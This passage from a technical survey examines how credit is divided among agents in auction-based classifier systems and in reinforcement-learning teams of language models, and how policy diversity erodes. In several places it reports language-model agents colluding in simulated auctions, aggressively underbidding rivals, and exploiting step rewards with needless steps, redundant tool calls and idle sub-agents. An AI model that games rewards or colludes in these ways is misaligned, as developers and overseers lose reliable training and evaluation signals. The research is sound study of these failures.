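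The market can correct this if a new agent makes the same move as R6 but bids only in state E. With a bid of 500, it wins there and makes a profit of 500 each time. R6 now wins only in state F, where it loses 450 each time until the program removes it. R4 then has no buyer for state F, and R5 takes over. This correction requires the system to create an agent that can tell E from F. Baum's theoretical result avoids the problem by assuming that agents make only profitable trades, so R6 would never buy state F.

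An agent in one of Baum and Durdanovic's own experiments made the same kind of loss. The machine was solving Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player frees one car by sliding others out of the way. In one solution, the last agent bought a position for 13.74 and received a reward of only 13, but it survived because it made a profit on other puzzles.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) offers a stronger guarantee for one-step decisions. It describes an agent that chooses by running an auction among hypotheses. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The hypothesis that makes the highest promise it can afford wins, pays what it promised and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money.

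Their auction adds some money so that every hypothesis can be tested repeatedly. In one version, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. In round 1,000, the first hypothesis receives 0.001 and the tenth receives 0.00001. The amount added per round shrinks towards zero, but the total each hypothesis receives grows without limit. The system can therefore keep testing hypotheses without false promises distorting its average estimate in the long run.

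In the earlier two-state task, the over-general rule "always A" averaged 500, although 550 was possible. A hypothesis can promise 1,000 for A in state 1 and 100 for B in state 2, and the actual rewards will always match. Once the rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees an average equivalent to at least 550 in the long run, but it sets no limit on how long that takes. The theory considers only the reward from the current decision, and hypotheses don't sell states to one another, so it doesn't address credit for dead ends in a longer task.

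Two designs for language-model agents handle dead ends differently. *Economy of Minds* (2026) gives each agent a fixed bid and two prompts, the first of which sets when it may act and the second what it does. All agents share one unmodified language model. Because its bid is fixed, an agent offers the same amount wherever its first prompt lets it act, so it could overpay like R6 unless that prompt detects the dead end.

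*Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) instead passes the actual reward backwards once the episode ends. Each agent keeps a share and passes back the rest. Suppose the reward is 1, the last of three agents passes back 80 per cent, and the other two pass back half. The last agent keeps 0.2, the middle one 0.4 and the first 0.2, and the program discards the remaining 0.2. If an episode earns nothing, its agents receive no credit, even if other episodes succeeded. However, the middle agent receives 0.4 from a successful episode even if it did nothing useful.

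### Too few bidders, or bidders that collude

Prices are informative only if bidders compete. In an example from Chang and colleagues, two agents value the right to act at 1 and 2. If the first bids 100 and the second bids 0, the first wins and pays nothing. The second would have to pay 100 to win, so neither has a reason to change its bid, and the worse agent keeps acting. In the Hayek machine, an owner can likewise keep the world by bidding a huge amount and paying itself. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) suggests charging owners a small rent to discourage this.

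In a one-step second-price auction with truthful bids, the winner's profit equals the amount by which it improves on the next-best agent. If the winner's action is worth 0.8 and the next best is worth 0.6, the winner makes 0.2, which is also what the system would lose without it. This is close to a difference reward, which compares the team's score with and without an agent's action. If the winner has an exact copy, its profit falls to zero, which correctly reflects its contribution but leaves it no money to cover the cost of running.

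Language-model agents have real running costs. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) extends Chang and colleagues' approach to agents with similar abilities but different costs and prompts. Each agent learns how far to lower its bid to make a profit without losing too many auctions. In the paper's experiments, imperfect competition left enough profit for the system to work, but the market collapsed when there was no competition.

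Collusion could make a large market behave like a small one. Suppose two copies value the right at 0.8 and the next-best agent bids 0.6. If the copies compete, the price is 0.8. If one agrees to stay out, the price falls to 0.6, and under a money-conserving rule the seller loses the difference. If every rival stays out, the seller receives nothing. Stage-setting agents lose the most, since their income depends on later bids. Chang and colleagues didn't test collusion. In their main experiments, the copies shared one bidding network, and using separate networks made little difference to overall performance.

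Using different models may not prevent collusion. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) tested language models as buyers and sellers in a simulated market and found that sellers running different models did not always collude less than sellers running the same model. Those sellers traded goods, so the experiment doesn't show how often bidders for the right to act would collude.

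Honest bids can also be wrong, since *MarketBench* (2026) reports that language models are poor at predicting how well they will do on a task. Giving a model a short summary of its past results improved its estimates, but they remained far from ideal. The paper therefore proposes scoring bids with outside information about each bidder's reliability. This could improve the choice of agent, but a central evaluator would then make part of a decision that was supposed to depend on price.

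Income can also reflect bargaining skill. In a simulated job market in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), GPT-OSS-120B won the largest market share by aggressively underbidding its rivals. Gemini-2.5 spent 13 per cent of rounds on training to build its reputation. A system that copied agents according to their wealth would select for these strategies as well as for competence.

### When several agents must act at once

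Selling the whole world to one agent prevents the parallel action that Holland's message list allowed. The owner must also price everything, including parts of the world its action doesn't affect.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose dividing the world into separate goods. Agents would buy only the goods they need, and several agents could act at the same time. For example, one agent could own the door and another the lamp. If the lamp didn't affect any reward, no one would have a reason to pay to switch it on, so its owner couldn't claim part of the payoff for reaching the charger.

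They identify two difficulties and leave both unsolved. When some goods are worth more together than separately, finding prices that match buyers with sellers is often computationally intractable. It is also unclear how to divide a world that the agents can see only in part. Their algorithm assumes a method that solves both, and they report no experiments with the algorithm.

The proposal also assumes that each agent's action changes only the goods it owns. Two robots carrying a table violate this assumption, because both act on the same table and neither can move it alone. If one robot owned the table, it would have to pay the other for its help, and an auction for the table wouldn't determine how much that help was worth. Teams of policies with a shared reward often face the same problem, so buying and selling turns can't by itself divide the credit for their joint work.

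## Dividing a shared reward among learned policies

When several agents have to act simultaneously, developers usually train the team on a shared reward. Like profit sharing, this method immediately credits a policy that sets up later success, however early it acts, but it also credits a policy that did nothing.

### How an idle policy gains from its teammates' work

Language-model teams mostly learn by policy-gradient methods. The team attempts a task many times, and training makes actions more likely if they preceded a better score than usual and less likely if they preceded a worse one. GRPO, a widely used version, scores several attempts at the same problem and compares each score with their average.

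Suppose a solver answers a maths question, and a checker can either check the answer or return a blank. The team scores 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Four attempts might go like this:

| Attempt | Checker's action | Team's score | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blank | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Blank | 1 | +0.5 |
| 3 | Blank | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | Check | 0 | −0.5 |

Together, these attempts push the checker towards blanks by 0.5 and away from checking by 0.5, because the solver got two answers right on its own and the checker's blanks were rewarded too.

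Over many groups, such accidents cancel out. If checking helps, training should eventually favour it, but the signal is weak when the solver is already good. Suppose the team is right 90 per cent of the time after an empty reply and 92 per cent of the time after a check. It would take about 1,600 attempts of each kind for that difference to reach twice its standard error. Until then, any other part of the training method that slightly favours empty replies can outweigh the benefit of checking.

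### Earlier remedies

Researchers met this problem long before language models. In the 1990s, some gave each agent in a team its own classifier system, so the program had to divide credit among the agents and again among each agent's rules. Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed the difference reward. Recent work such as *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) still cites Tumer's 2002 paper with colleagues on agents that learn sequences of actions. The formula is:

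difference reward of agent i = G(all actions) − G(all actions, with agent i's replaced by a default)

An agent's difference reward is the team's score, G, minus the score the team would have got if that agent had taken a default action, which is often to do nothing. An agent whose action doesn't change the team's score gets 0, however well its teammates do. The subtracted score doesn't depend on what the agent did, so any change in its action that raises its difference reward raises the team's score by the same amount.

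In 2018, Sunehag and colleagues introduced value-decomposition networks, which learn a separate value for each agent and require these values to add up to the team's value. One problem they wanted to solve was the "lazy agent", which arises when one agent has learned something useful and a second agent's attempts to learn interfere with the first. This lowers the shared reward, so training discourages the second agent from acting.

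Foerster and colleagues published counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, or COMA, in the same year. As *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises it, COMA uses a counterfactual baseline to isolate the effect of each agent's action on the team's return. A critic network estimates the team's return for each action one agent could have taken, with the other agents' actions held fixed. COMA averages these estimates, weighted by how likely the agent was to take each action, and subtracts this baseline from the estimate for the action the agent took.

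If the checker returns a blank three-quarters of the time, the average is 0.905. Checking then gets a credit of 0.92 − 0.905 = 0.015, and a blank gets −0.005. COMA needs no extra attempts, but its credit is only as accurate as the critic's estimates. It also needs a fixed list of possible actions, which an agent writing free text doesn't have.

### Three agents, one of them idle

Suppose a task gives a reward of 1, either A or B can complete it alone, and C has no effect. All three take part. Without A, B would still complete the task, so A's difference reward is 1 − 1 = 0. B's is 0 for the same reason, and C's is 0 because C does not affect the outcome.

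The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, gives a different answer. It imagines the agents joining one at a time, records how much each one adds to the team's score, and averages over every possible order:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
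| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Both methods deny C any credit, but they treat A and B differently. The difference becomes clearer beside a second team, in which A and B are both needed:

| Team | Difference rewards for A, B and C | Shapley values for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A or B alone suffices | 0, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| A and B are both needed | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

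Shapley values always add up to the payoff, but here they are identical for both teams, even though one team would keep its full payoff without A and the other would lose all of it. Difference rewards measure how much payoff a team would lose without each policy, so they distinguish the two teams. However, they add up to 0 for the team that can do without A and 2 for the team that can't. They also can't show that a team would lose its payoff without both A and B when either alone suffices.

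Difference rewards can also make a useful agent idle. If working carries a small penalty, the less often A or B works, the more necessary the other becomes, so training tends to end with one working and the other idle. This completes the task with the smallest total penalty but leaves no backup.

Value decomposition gives A and B the same credit here as the Shapley value does, but it mispredicts the score. If each works half the time, independently of the other, the best additive fit assigns each a credit of 0.5. It then predicts a score of 1.25 when both work and 0.25 when neither does, but the actual scores are 1 and 0.

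Like the Shapley value, the bucket brigade's equal split gives two copies of a rule half the reward each. But it also gives half to an idle rule, whose Shapley value would be 0.

The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Zhang (2026) points out in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, that leaving out one agent at a time takes as many counterfactual evaluations as there are agents. According to Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, exact Shapley values require a score for every possible subset of the team. That is eight subsets for three agents, 1,024 for ten and over a million for 20.

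Sampling random orders takes less computation. With ten agents, 100 orders take at most 1,000 runs. In the example where A or B alone suffices, 100 orders would typically give an estimate of A's share within about 0.05 of one-half.

### Lazy agents in a language-model team

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found a lazy agent in ReMA, a system that trains two language-model agents to solve maths problems. A meta-thinking agent plans and monitors the work, and a reasoning agent carries it out. The agents take turns and use the same network with different instructions. ReMA scores only the final answer and applies that score to every turn.

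In one example, the agents had to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The meta-thinking agent noticed the repeated L but overlooked the repeated E, so it calculated 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoning agent returned a blank and then gave 2,520 as the final answer.

The result surprised Zhang and colleagues because the agents act in sequence. An empty reply affects everything that follows, which ought to discourage laziness.

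To measure a step's influence, they blocked the model's attention to the text of that step and calculated how much the model's predictions for the next step changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. After ReMA's training, the reasoning agent had much less than the meta-thinking agent.

Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, also fell from 75.0 to 74.4 per cent, a difference of only three problems. Telling the agents not to give trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6 per cent, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

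A confident mistake that misleads the other agent can have a large influence on the next step while making the answer worse, so the measure can identify an idle agent but not a harmful one.

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to a term in the training formula that divides each attempt's update by its number of turns. If a two-turn conversation and a six-turn one both end in a right answer, each turn of the shorter one gets three times the weight. During the first 20 training steps, conversations with blank or copied replies were consistently shorter than the others, so their successes got extra weight.

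This explanation is incomplete because the division also triples the weight of a short conversation that fails. Zhang and colleagues write that training penalises short failures less, but their formula implies that it penalises them more. If short and long conversations succeeded equally often, the two effects would roughly cancel.

Their own system, Dr. MAMR, drops the division and adds two signals. The first scores each step's influence on the next, averaged over similar steps in other attempts so that the score depends less on exact wording. The second scores restarts, in which the reasoning agent can discard its earlier replies and begin again. A restart gets +1 if ignoring those replies makes a right final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and −1 if it does the reverse.

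The table gives average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks, in per cent:

| Size of model | One agent, trained with GRPO | Two agents, untrained | Two agents, ReMA | Two agents, Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 45.7 | 30.6 | 42.6 | 48.1 |
| 7 billion | 55.1 | 50.2 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| 14 billion | 58.1 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

At every model size, the ReMA pair did worse on average than a single trained agent, and the Dr. MAMR pair did better. Dr. MAMR's lead over the single agent grew from 2.4 points for the smallest model to 4.4 for the largest.

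Removing one part of Dr. MAMR at a time gives better evidence about the causes than the theory does. On OlympiadBench, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 52.3 per cent with the full method. It scored 47.9 when Zhang and colleagues restored division by the number of turns, 45.3 without the influence signal and 50.6 without restarts. The division therefore seems to matter, but removing it wasn't enough to reach the full method's score.

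Training was also more stable with Dr. MAMR. ReMA's average reward fell to zero after about 150 steps with the 7-billion-parameter model, while Dr. MAMR's did not collapse. Both agents' influence rose under Dr. MAMR, but this is weak evidence of better teamwork because the method trains on influence directly.

### Removing an agent to measure its contribution

A more direct test is to remove an agent and score the answer again. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, do this with a Thinker, which writes out some reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and answers. Their method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer the same question without the Thinker's message. The Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the solo score:

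| Pair's answer | Solver's answer alone | Thinker's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | +1 |
| Right | Right | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | −1 |

This is a difference reward with silence as the default action. It doesn't work for the Solver, because removing the Solver would leave no answer to score. The Solver's reward is instead a weighted mix of the pair's score and the solo score, with more weight on the pair's score if the Thinker has helped in the past.

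The program then compares the Thinker's credits within each group of attempts, so a credit of 0 can still lead to an update. If three messages are redundant and a fourth is harmful, the credits are 0, 0, 0 and −1. The redundant messages score above the average of −0.25, so training makes them more likely.

Li and colleagues trained four models with GRPO and tested them on MATH500. For three of them, they also removed the Thinker after training. Accuracy is in per cent:

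| Model | Untrained pair | Pair trained with a shared reward | Pair trained with CCPO | CCPO's Solver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 54.0 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.2 | 51.8 | 53.4 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.4 | 75.4 | 77.6 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 46.4 | 78.0 | 79.4 | – |

CCPO scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher than the shared reward for all four models. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and Li and colleagues ran each setting only once, so no single gain is convincing. CCPO also used extra computation for the solo answers.

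The gains varied more on other tests. CCPO scored higher in 13 of the 18 GRPO comparisons and lower in five. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, it raised Llama's accuracy from 25 to 35 per cent but lowered Qwen2.5 7B's from 57.5 to 45. With another training method, GSPO, CCPO lowered Olmo 3 7B's MATH500 accuracy from 87.0 to 84.4 per cent. Li and colleagues observe that a shared reward remains competitive, especially where the Solver can already answer many questions alone.

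Some of the gain seems to have come from a better Solver, as the last column of the table shows. For Llama and Qwen2.5 7B, CCPO's Solver working alone scored slightly higher than the pair trained with a shared reward. The Thinker still added between 1.4 and 4.6 points.

Li and colleagues' theory also gives little reason to expect much from the Thinker's credit alone. They prove that, before any rescaling, subtracting the solo score can change the update's noise but not its expected value, provided that the Thinker's message can't affect that score. They show when the update would be less noisy than with the raw shared reward, but GRPO already subtracts the group's average from that reward.

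Suppose the pair and the Solver alone are each right three-quarters of the time, and their results on the question are independent. Subtracting the solo score then gives twice the variance of subtracting the average. Giving both runs the same random events would reduce this variance, because luck that affects both scores would cancel. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) uses this idea for single agents. In the example, subtracting the solo score would give lower variance than subtracting the average only if the correlation between the two scores were above one-half.

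### Asking the agents for ratings

Li and colleagues also tested SEPO, which avoids the solo runs by asking the agents to rate themselves and each other on a fixed scale. The program converts the ratings into each agent's share of responsibility and combines that with a verifier's score of +1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one:

reward for a right answer = 1 + 0.2 × (agent's share − its average share in the group)

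reward for a wrong answer = −1 − 0.2 × (agent's share − its average share in the group)

If the Thinker's share is 0.7 and its average is 0.5, it receives 1.04 for a right answer and −1.04 for a wrong one. A larger share increases both the credit and the penalty.

Li and colleagues designed the adjustment to be small so that the verifier's score would dominate. That works when a group contains both right and wrong answers. If all four answers are right, subtracting the average removes the verifier's score and leaves only the differences in ratings. GRPO and GSPO normally also divide by the group's standard deviation, which would scale these small differences up to the same size as differences in correctness. A shared reward would produce no update for such a group, while SEPO's update would depend entirely on the agents' ratings. This is an inference from the formulas, not an experimental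 result.

In three tests with GSPO, SEPO matched or slightly beat the shared reward on MATH500. The largest gain was on AMC23, where the score of a team of two different models rose from 72.5 to 82.5 per cent, a difference of four problems. On MinervaMath, SEPO did worse in two of the three tests. Li and colleagues warn that agents might exploit self- and peer-ratings.

Developers can also have a separate language model read the conversation and assign credit. Zhang's survey of credit assignment describes LLM-MCA, which turns such a model's written assessment into a score for each agent. In QLLM, a language model writes a short program that calculates the scores.

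The survey also proves that a transcript may not show even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a policy calls a tool on half of its tasks, depending on a condition that the transcript doesn't record, and every task succeeds. The tool may have been essential where it was called and irrelevant elsewhere, or it may have been irrelevant where it was called and would have ruined the other tasks.

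The two cases produce identical transcripts, but calling the tool raises the average success rate by 50 percentage points in one and lowers it by 50 in the other. To tell the cases apart, the program would have to restore the situation that existed before each decision and try both actions.

### Shapley credit for language-model teams

Yang and colleagues propose using Shapley values to divide the reward when a team succeeds, then dividing each agent's credit among its messages. Their contribution is a theory with no experiments. A judge, which could be another language model, labels each message +1, 0 or −1 according to whether it furthered the agent's contribution. If the agent sent k messages, each one gets:

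message's credit = agent's credit × (1/k + λ × (label − average label))

The constant λ controls how much the labels affect each message's share of the credit. If an agent has a credit of 0.6 and sends three messages labelled +1, 0 and −1, a λ of 0.25 gives the messages 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05. The total is still 0.6, so an agent can't get more credit by sending extra messages. When a team fails, the method searches for the first harmful message and trains the policy to prefer a better one.

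Yang and colleagues also state that duplicating another agent's work earns almost no credit. The team in which A or B alone suffices is a counterexample, since B duplicates A's work and gets half the reward. If ten agents did the same work, each would get a tenth. Shapley credit therefore limits the reward for duplication as fitness sharing does, but doesn't remove it.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes SHARP, a system that adds together a team accuracy reward given to every agent, a Shapley-based reward for each agent's contribution, and a reward for using tools well. According to Zhang, SHARP improved on single-agent systems by an average of 23.7 per cent and on other multi-agent systems by 14.1 per cent in its developers' tests. These comparisons support the combination of rewards but don't show how much the Shapley-based reward added. An idle agent also still receives the team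 accuracy reward.

Shapley values take much less computation when the score is a sum of separate items. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares credit rules on a run in which two members of a team reported the same correct finding and a third made only wrong claims. Suppose the finding adds 1 to the team's score and the third member made one wrong claim, which subtracts 0.25. The team then scores 0.75.

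A shared reward gives 0.75 to each member, including the one that lowered the score. Rewarding each member for its own success would give 1 to each of the two that reported the finding, although the team's score counts the finding only once. Shapley credit gives those two 0.5 each and the third member −0.25. The program can compute these credits from the list of claims without running the team again.

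### Rewarding single steps

Many developers also reward intermediate steps, because it is hard to judge any particular action from one score for a long task. This can recreate the way the bucket brigade rewarded subgoals. A policy gets a step reward for doing something that usually leads to success, even when it doesn't this time.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys how policies exploit such rewards. They add needless steps when each step earns a reward, write longer messages when a judge scores messages, and make redundant tool calls when successful calls earn a reward. If parallel work earns a bonus, the policy that coordinates the team may start sub-agents that do nothing useful.

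Moonshot, the company that develops the Kimi models, gave bonuses of this kind only temporarily. It trained Kimi K2.5 to coordinate up to 100 sub-agents with this reward:

reward = task result + λ₁ × bonus for parallel work + λ₂ × bonus for sub-agents that finish

The company reports that it reduced both weights to zero during training. The bonuses could therefore encourage early attempts at delegation without determining the final behaviour. If a parallel-work bonus of 0.3 were permanent, a plan that succeeded 75 per cent of the time with useless sub-agents would earn 1.05 on average, more than the 1.00 from a plan that always succeeded without them. Moonshot hasn't published the exact schedule, and Zhang found no theory of how to choose one.

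Step rewards also failed when Zhang and colleagues tried to fix ReMA's lazy agent by having a separate model score every turn. Training collapsed after about 30 steps, which they attribute to the agents exploiting the scores.

Another possible cause is their formula, which adds the step score to the ratio between the new and old policies' probabilities, not to the reward. Training normally caps that ratio, so a high step score could stop the policy from learning from successes while it continued to learn from failures. If the program followed the formula, the experiment is weak evidence about step rewards in general.

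Other results are more favourable. Zhang reports that MAPPA, in which an AI evaluator scores each action by each agent, improved performance on competition maths and data analysis. The reward depends on the evaluator's judgment, so a policy could still learn to produce steps that only look useful.

*Self-Credit* (2026) avoids a separate evaluator, though so far only for single agents. While working on a long task, the model writes summaries that cite the earlier turns containing important evidence. The program gives cited actions extra credit, unless the model cites them just as often in failed attempts at the same task as in successful ones. This method beat the strongest alternatives by 4.9 points on GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, and by 4.7 on xBench-DeepSearch, a test of web research. The comparison with failed attempts was especially important for the gain.

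### Comparison with the classifier failures

The main failures of classifier systems each have a counterpart in these teams, though the evidence for the counterparts varies:

| Failure in classifier systems | Counterpart among policies | Methods that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for presence | A shared reward reinforces an idle agent | Difference rewards, CCPO, Shapley credit |
| Payment for subgoals | A step earns a reward without helping the final result | Temporary bonuses, comparison with failed attempts |
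| Reward earned elsewhere | Scores from easy tasks affect updates on hard ones | Comparison within one problem, separate averages for each agent |

The evidence is strongest for the failure in which agents are rewarded just for being present, since experiments have found idle agents in trained teams. Dr. MAMR addresses this failure less directly, because it trains on influence rather than contribution.

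In a learning classifier system, an over-general rule such as "always A" could survive because it earned a reward of 1,000 in one state, even though it failed in another. GRPO limits this by scoring each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem, so a policy's success on an easy problem doesn't raise its relative score on a hard one.

The problem can return when agents do different jobs. Suppose a search agent's tasks have an average score of 0.9 and a coding agent's tasks have an average of 0.3. If the program subtracts the overall average of 0.6 from both agents' scores, an ordinary action by the search agent appears 0.3 better than usual and one by the coding agent appears 0.3 worse. Dr. MAS, another system in Zhang's survey of credit assignment, subtracts each agent's own average instead. It improved accuracy on maths tasks by 5.6 per cent and trained stably where ordinary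 multi-agent GRPO did not.

This example also shows a difference from classifier systems. A rule with 0.3 more strength than its rivals would have more offspring and could displace them. The extra 0.3 gives the search agent no lasting advantage, because training compares that agent's possible actions with one another and the extra applies to all of them. The extra cancels out on average and only adds noise. If scores are 0 or 1, it doubles the average squared size of the search agent's signal, from 0.09 to 0.18.

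An idle policy fails to improve, and the team loses whatever that policy could have added. It doesn't push out its teammates as a free-riding rule can, because gradient training doesn't copy or delete policies. When two agents share a network, as in ReMA, there is a further harm, because updates from the idle agent's turns also change the parameters that the other agent uses.

The match becomes much closer if developers use credit to decide which policies to copy or remove. In the team where A or B alone suffices, a program that removed every agent with a difference reward of 0 would remove all three, and the team would lose its whole payoff. Removing one agent and measuring again would avoid this, since B's difference reward rises to 1 once A is gone.

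## Loss of diversity among learned policies

Training can make the policies in a team more alike without changing how many there are. Researchers use "diversity" to mean several different things that a team might lose when this happens.

A model has varied outputs if it answers the same question in different ways on different attempts. A team has different skills if some members can do things others can't. Models have independent errors if a mistake by one doesn't make the same mistake by another more likely. Each of these can occur without the others. A model that words one solution in ten ways has varied outputs but only one method, and two models equally good at arithmetic may get different sums wrong.

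The loss of different skills most resembles the loss of rules in a classifier system, which leaves the population with no rule for some situation. Narrower outputs can lead to the same result, because a model's attempts resemble a population of strategies in which training makes the successful ones more common. Unlike a deleted rule, however, a strategy that becomes rare usually keeps a nonzero probability. Correlated errors have no close counterpart in the loss of rules, because they make a second opinion less useful even if no skill has disappeared.

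### How training narrows one model's outputs

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers often makes a model more reliable on a single attempt but less varied across many attempts. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes a common explanation, which is that a model samples its most likely correct responses most often, so training reinforces them most often.

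Suppose a model solves equations by method A or method B and uses B on 20 per cent of attempts. If it makes a group of eight attempts at each problem, 83 per cent of groups include B. If A works better on most problems, training reduces B's share, and once that share is 2 per cent, only 15 per cent of groups include B. On a problem that only B can solve, all eight attempts fail in the other 85 per cent of groups, so GRPO makes no update in B's favour. Similarly, a memory rule gets no credit if its message never reaches the list.

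Measurements on language models are consistent with this loss of diversity. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compares a Qwen2.5 model's correct answers on six maths tests before and after GRPO. All three measures of variety fell on all six tests. On one measure, variety fell from 0.59 to 0.38 for grade-school problems but only from 0.48 to 0.44 for olympiad problems. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that several standard training methods reduce a model's chance of solving a problem when it is given many attempts.

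Some evidence for this loss of diversity is weaker than it sounds. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's success on a single attempt by 2.1 percentage points, while its success within 64 attempts fell from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. The paper calls the result decisive, but those figures match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the difference may be a single problem. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* points out that an overall decline doesn't prove that training taught the model nothing new.

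*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) found that many language models played games with little variety and still played badly, so they had not narrowed to the best strategy. Training on examples that showed several equally good moves partly restored the variety.

A strategy that a model doesn't use may not be lost. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) distinguishes a model that never starts a kind of solution from one that starts it and then goes wrong. If a model that never starts the solution can still finish it when given the first step, a prompt may be enough to bring the strategy back.

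### Teams trained on one reward

Whether a team loses anything when its members become alike depends on how the reward combines their work. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, work this out for agents that divide their effort among tasks. Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to spend on two tasks, and the team's score is the score of its worse task:

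| What decides a task's score | Both agents split their effort evenly | Each agent takes one task |
|---|---|---|
| The largest effort by any one agent | 0.5 | 1 |
| The average effort | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Specialising doubles the team's score in the first row and makes no difference in the second. In simulations, Amir and colleagues also found that teams with a separate policy for each agent lost their advantage when agents could observe more. Agents that share one network can then still behave differently and take on different roles.

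Shared rewards have a reputation for merging agents' roles. *Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry* (2026) cites reports that team rewards produced uniform strategies in Neural MMO, a simulated world with many agents, although complementary roles would have helped. The effect was weaker in the paper's own experiment. Five agents, each one of three unit types, fought five enemies in a version of StarCraft, and one network controlled all five agents. The rewards were either individual, in proportion to the damage each agent did, or shared.

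| Can an agent see its own unit type? | Reward | Unit type recoverable from the network | Difference between agents' actions | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Individual | 73% | 1.23 | 48% |
| Yes | Shared | 75% | 1.07 | 39% |
| No | Individual | 49% | 1.13 | 39% |
| No | Shared | 49% | 0.98 | 24% |

With a shared reward, the agents acted somewhat more alike and won less often, but the network's internal information about unit types hardly changed. Each row averages only three runs, and the results varied enough between runs that the differences in actions could be due to chance.

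*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that learned policies do not inevitably merge. It describes training teams of up to nine agents that all used the same 120-billion-parameter model and received the same credit for the team's result. One agent acted as chief executive and hired the others, giving each a role description. In 15 software-building environments, the share of hires in building roles fell by 25.8 percentage points during training, while the shares in lead and verification roles rose by 11.5 and 13.5 points. Agents with different titles also behaved differently. Lead engineers spent 6.5 per cent of their tool calls on coordination, compared with 31 per cent for other specialists.

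Zarov and colleagues show that a shared reward can produce distinct roles, but they had no comparison team trained with individual credit, so they do not show that a shared reward is the best way to produce them. The roles also seem to have improved the team's speed more than its ability. Eight independent attempts, with a selector choosing among them, reached similar average scores but took nearly twice as long.

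Smaller models may need some separate weights to take on different roles. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), seven agents played Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if someone cleans the river. Each agent had its own adapter, a small set of extra trained weights. Three agents collected 57 to 60 apples each, three cleaned and collected none, and one hardly moved. When all seven shared an adapter, the division of labour disappeared. But distinct roles aren't always useful. In the cooking game Overcooked, a trained pair earned a high reward while one agent waited about 72 per cent of the time.

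A team can also keep its roles while each member's outputs narrow. *End-to-End Optimization of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Search Systems via Heterogeneous-Group-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a team in which one agent rewrote questions, another chose documents and a third answered. The rewriter settled on two short queries, and the agent choosing documents settled on two or three. This narrowing is consistent with each agent learning its own job, although the paper doesn't rule out a harmful collapse.

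### Models that make the same mistakes

In a team like Avalon-M1's, the reviewer and the builder have different roles but the same weights, so they may overlook the same error. Using models from different companies might seem to solve this.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The average was 42 per cent for 349 models on one leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 13 per cent, and 60 per cent for 71 models on another, where it would give 33 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

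However, two models can easily agree more often than random choice would predict. If one wrong answer to a question is especially plausible, both may pick it without having much else in common.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that also adjusts for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

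Suppose two models each answer 70 per cent of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 49 per cent and would share a wrong answer on another 3 per cent, so they would agree on 52 per cent. If they actually agree on 76 per cent, their similarity is the 24 points above chance divided by the 48 points possible, or 0.5. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, but it still treats all wrong answers as equally likely to be chosen.

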